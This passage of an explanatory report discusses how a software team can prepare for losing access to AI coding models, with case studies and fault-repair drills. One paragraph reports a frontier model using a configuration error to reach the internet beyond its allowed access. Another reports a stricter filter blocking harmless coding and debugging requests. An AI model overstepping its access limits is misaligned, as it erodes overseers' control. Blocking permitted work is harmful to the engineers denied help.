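The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Its new filter against cyberattacks was stricter and flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 sent the requests it blocked to Opus 4.8. So even after a model returns, a team may be unable to use it for some tasks. For example, such a filter might block an engineer's request for help repairing a hole in access control, because it looks for requests about that kind of weakness.

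The case shows that a model can become unavailable on the day the order arrives, for reasons unrelated to its customers. It is limited evidence about dependence, because hardly any team could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days, and most could return to whatever they had used the week before.

**OpenAI's notice to Cursor.** Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several companies. After SpaceX bought it, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November. That was 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers would still have been able to use supported OpenAI models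 in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. But Cursor would have lost its contractual right to future models.

The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and widens access to its Astra models (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). A team that spent the autumn preparing to leave didn't need that work in the end, though it couldn't have known that in August.

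In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed training and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The people who had to manage without a model were therefore probably OpenAI's own staff. The case matters to customers mainly because a similar problem in a model already on sale could lead its maker to withdraw it just as suddenly.

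No model disappeared for good in any of these cases, and the longest interruption for customers lasted less than three weeks. On this evidence, it is more realistic to plan for losing the best model for a few weeks than for a future without any models.

A price rise would be less sudden but might last. If the invoicing company's model bill rose from $4,000 to $12,000 a month, engineers who could maintain the ledger themselves could cut the bill by using agents only for urgent work. Otherwise, the company would have to pay. Fable 5 also became more expensive for some users, because subscribers' plans covered it only until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits.

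Even a model that stays available can change. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that a new version can make a whole system better or worse even if the team changes nothing. The invoicing company should rerun its checks after a model update, including on tasks the agents previously did well.

### Repairing a fault without the model

The company can find out how dependent it is by practising. LeadDev reports that the software company Infobip occasionally checks whether its interns can solve a problem without AI. It treats this as a way to show interns and mentors where they stand, and not as a punishment. A drill for the invoicing service could work the same way:

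1. A colleague plants a fault in a copy of the service. For example, a €50 credit note takes €100 off a client's balance if the client has already paid part of the invoice.
2. Two engineers get only what a customer would report, that one client's balance is €50 too low. One of them is the person named for the ledger, and the other isn't.
3. They have two hours and no agent or chatbot. They may use the code, logs, tests and design notes.
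4. They find the cause, repair it, run the tests and release the repair to the copy.
5. They record how long each stage took and what they lacked.

The last step may reveal problems that have little to do with understanding. For example, the agent's account may be the only one with permission to release a change, or the design notes may exist only in old conversations with the model. Such problems are easy to fix when nothing is urgent.

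Another drill could use a security fault in a component that somebody else wrote. While testing its defences, OpenAI found such a fault in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Engineers can install the corrected version without understanding Brotli, but they need to know which of their programs contain it.

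Unread parts need a different exercise, because the company has decided that nobody has to be able to repair them. The engineers can switch them off and see whether the business could manage for 19 days, the length of time Fable 5 was gone. Without the dashboard, staff could look up sales in the ledger. If the layout code failed, the service could send plain invoices from a template that an engineer had written. If the company finds that it can't do without an unread part, it has put that part in the wrong place in the table.

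A half-day drill for two people, held twice a year, would take about 16 hours, compared with the 624 hours the company already spends on reading. No one seems to have tested whether such drills help with real failures. A planted fault is also easier to find than a real one, because the engineers know that it exists and that a colleague thought of it. Failing to find it is therefore more informative than finding it.

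### Another model can take over

A good objection is that all this practice is unnecessary, because a team that loses one model can switch to another. Code is ordinary text, and any capable model can read it. When Fable 5 disappeared, Anthropic moved new sessions to other models at once. A team can also keep a copy of an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run, so no vendor can switch it off.

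Lyu and colleagues describe a more ambitious version of this idea, which they call regenerative software. A team keeps the specifications, tests and tools, and has whichever model is available write the code again when necessary. In their survey of 80 people who had built coding agents, about 67% of those who gave a rating thought this approach effective, compared with about 54% for handing faults in code that nobody understands back to an AI. These are opinions from people who build such tools. Regeneration makes a team less dependent on any one model, but the interviewee who proposed it said that it makes reliable access to AI critical.

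Switching can fail in three ways. The same cause may affect several vendors at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, at about the time of the Fable 5 suspension, OpenAI was also asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The replacement may also be too weak to handle code that a stronger model wrote, particularly if nobody had to keep that code simple. And the team may have built its instructions and checks around the way the old model behaved. Some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had to rework theirs even when the new model was better.

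The invoicing company can test most of this. After the two engineers have worked without a model, a colleague plants a fault of similar difficulty and asks the backup model to find and repair it, using the company's usual instructions and tests. If the backup finds the fault and an engineer can tell that the repair is right, losing the main model would slow the company down somewhat. If the backup's repair passes every test but nobody can tell whether it splits clients' payments correctly, the company has that problem with both models.
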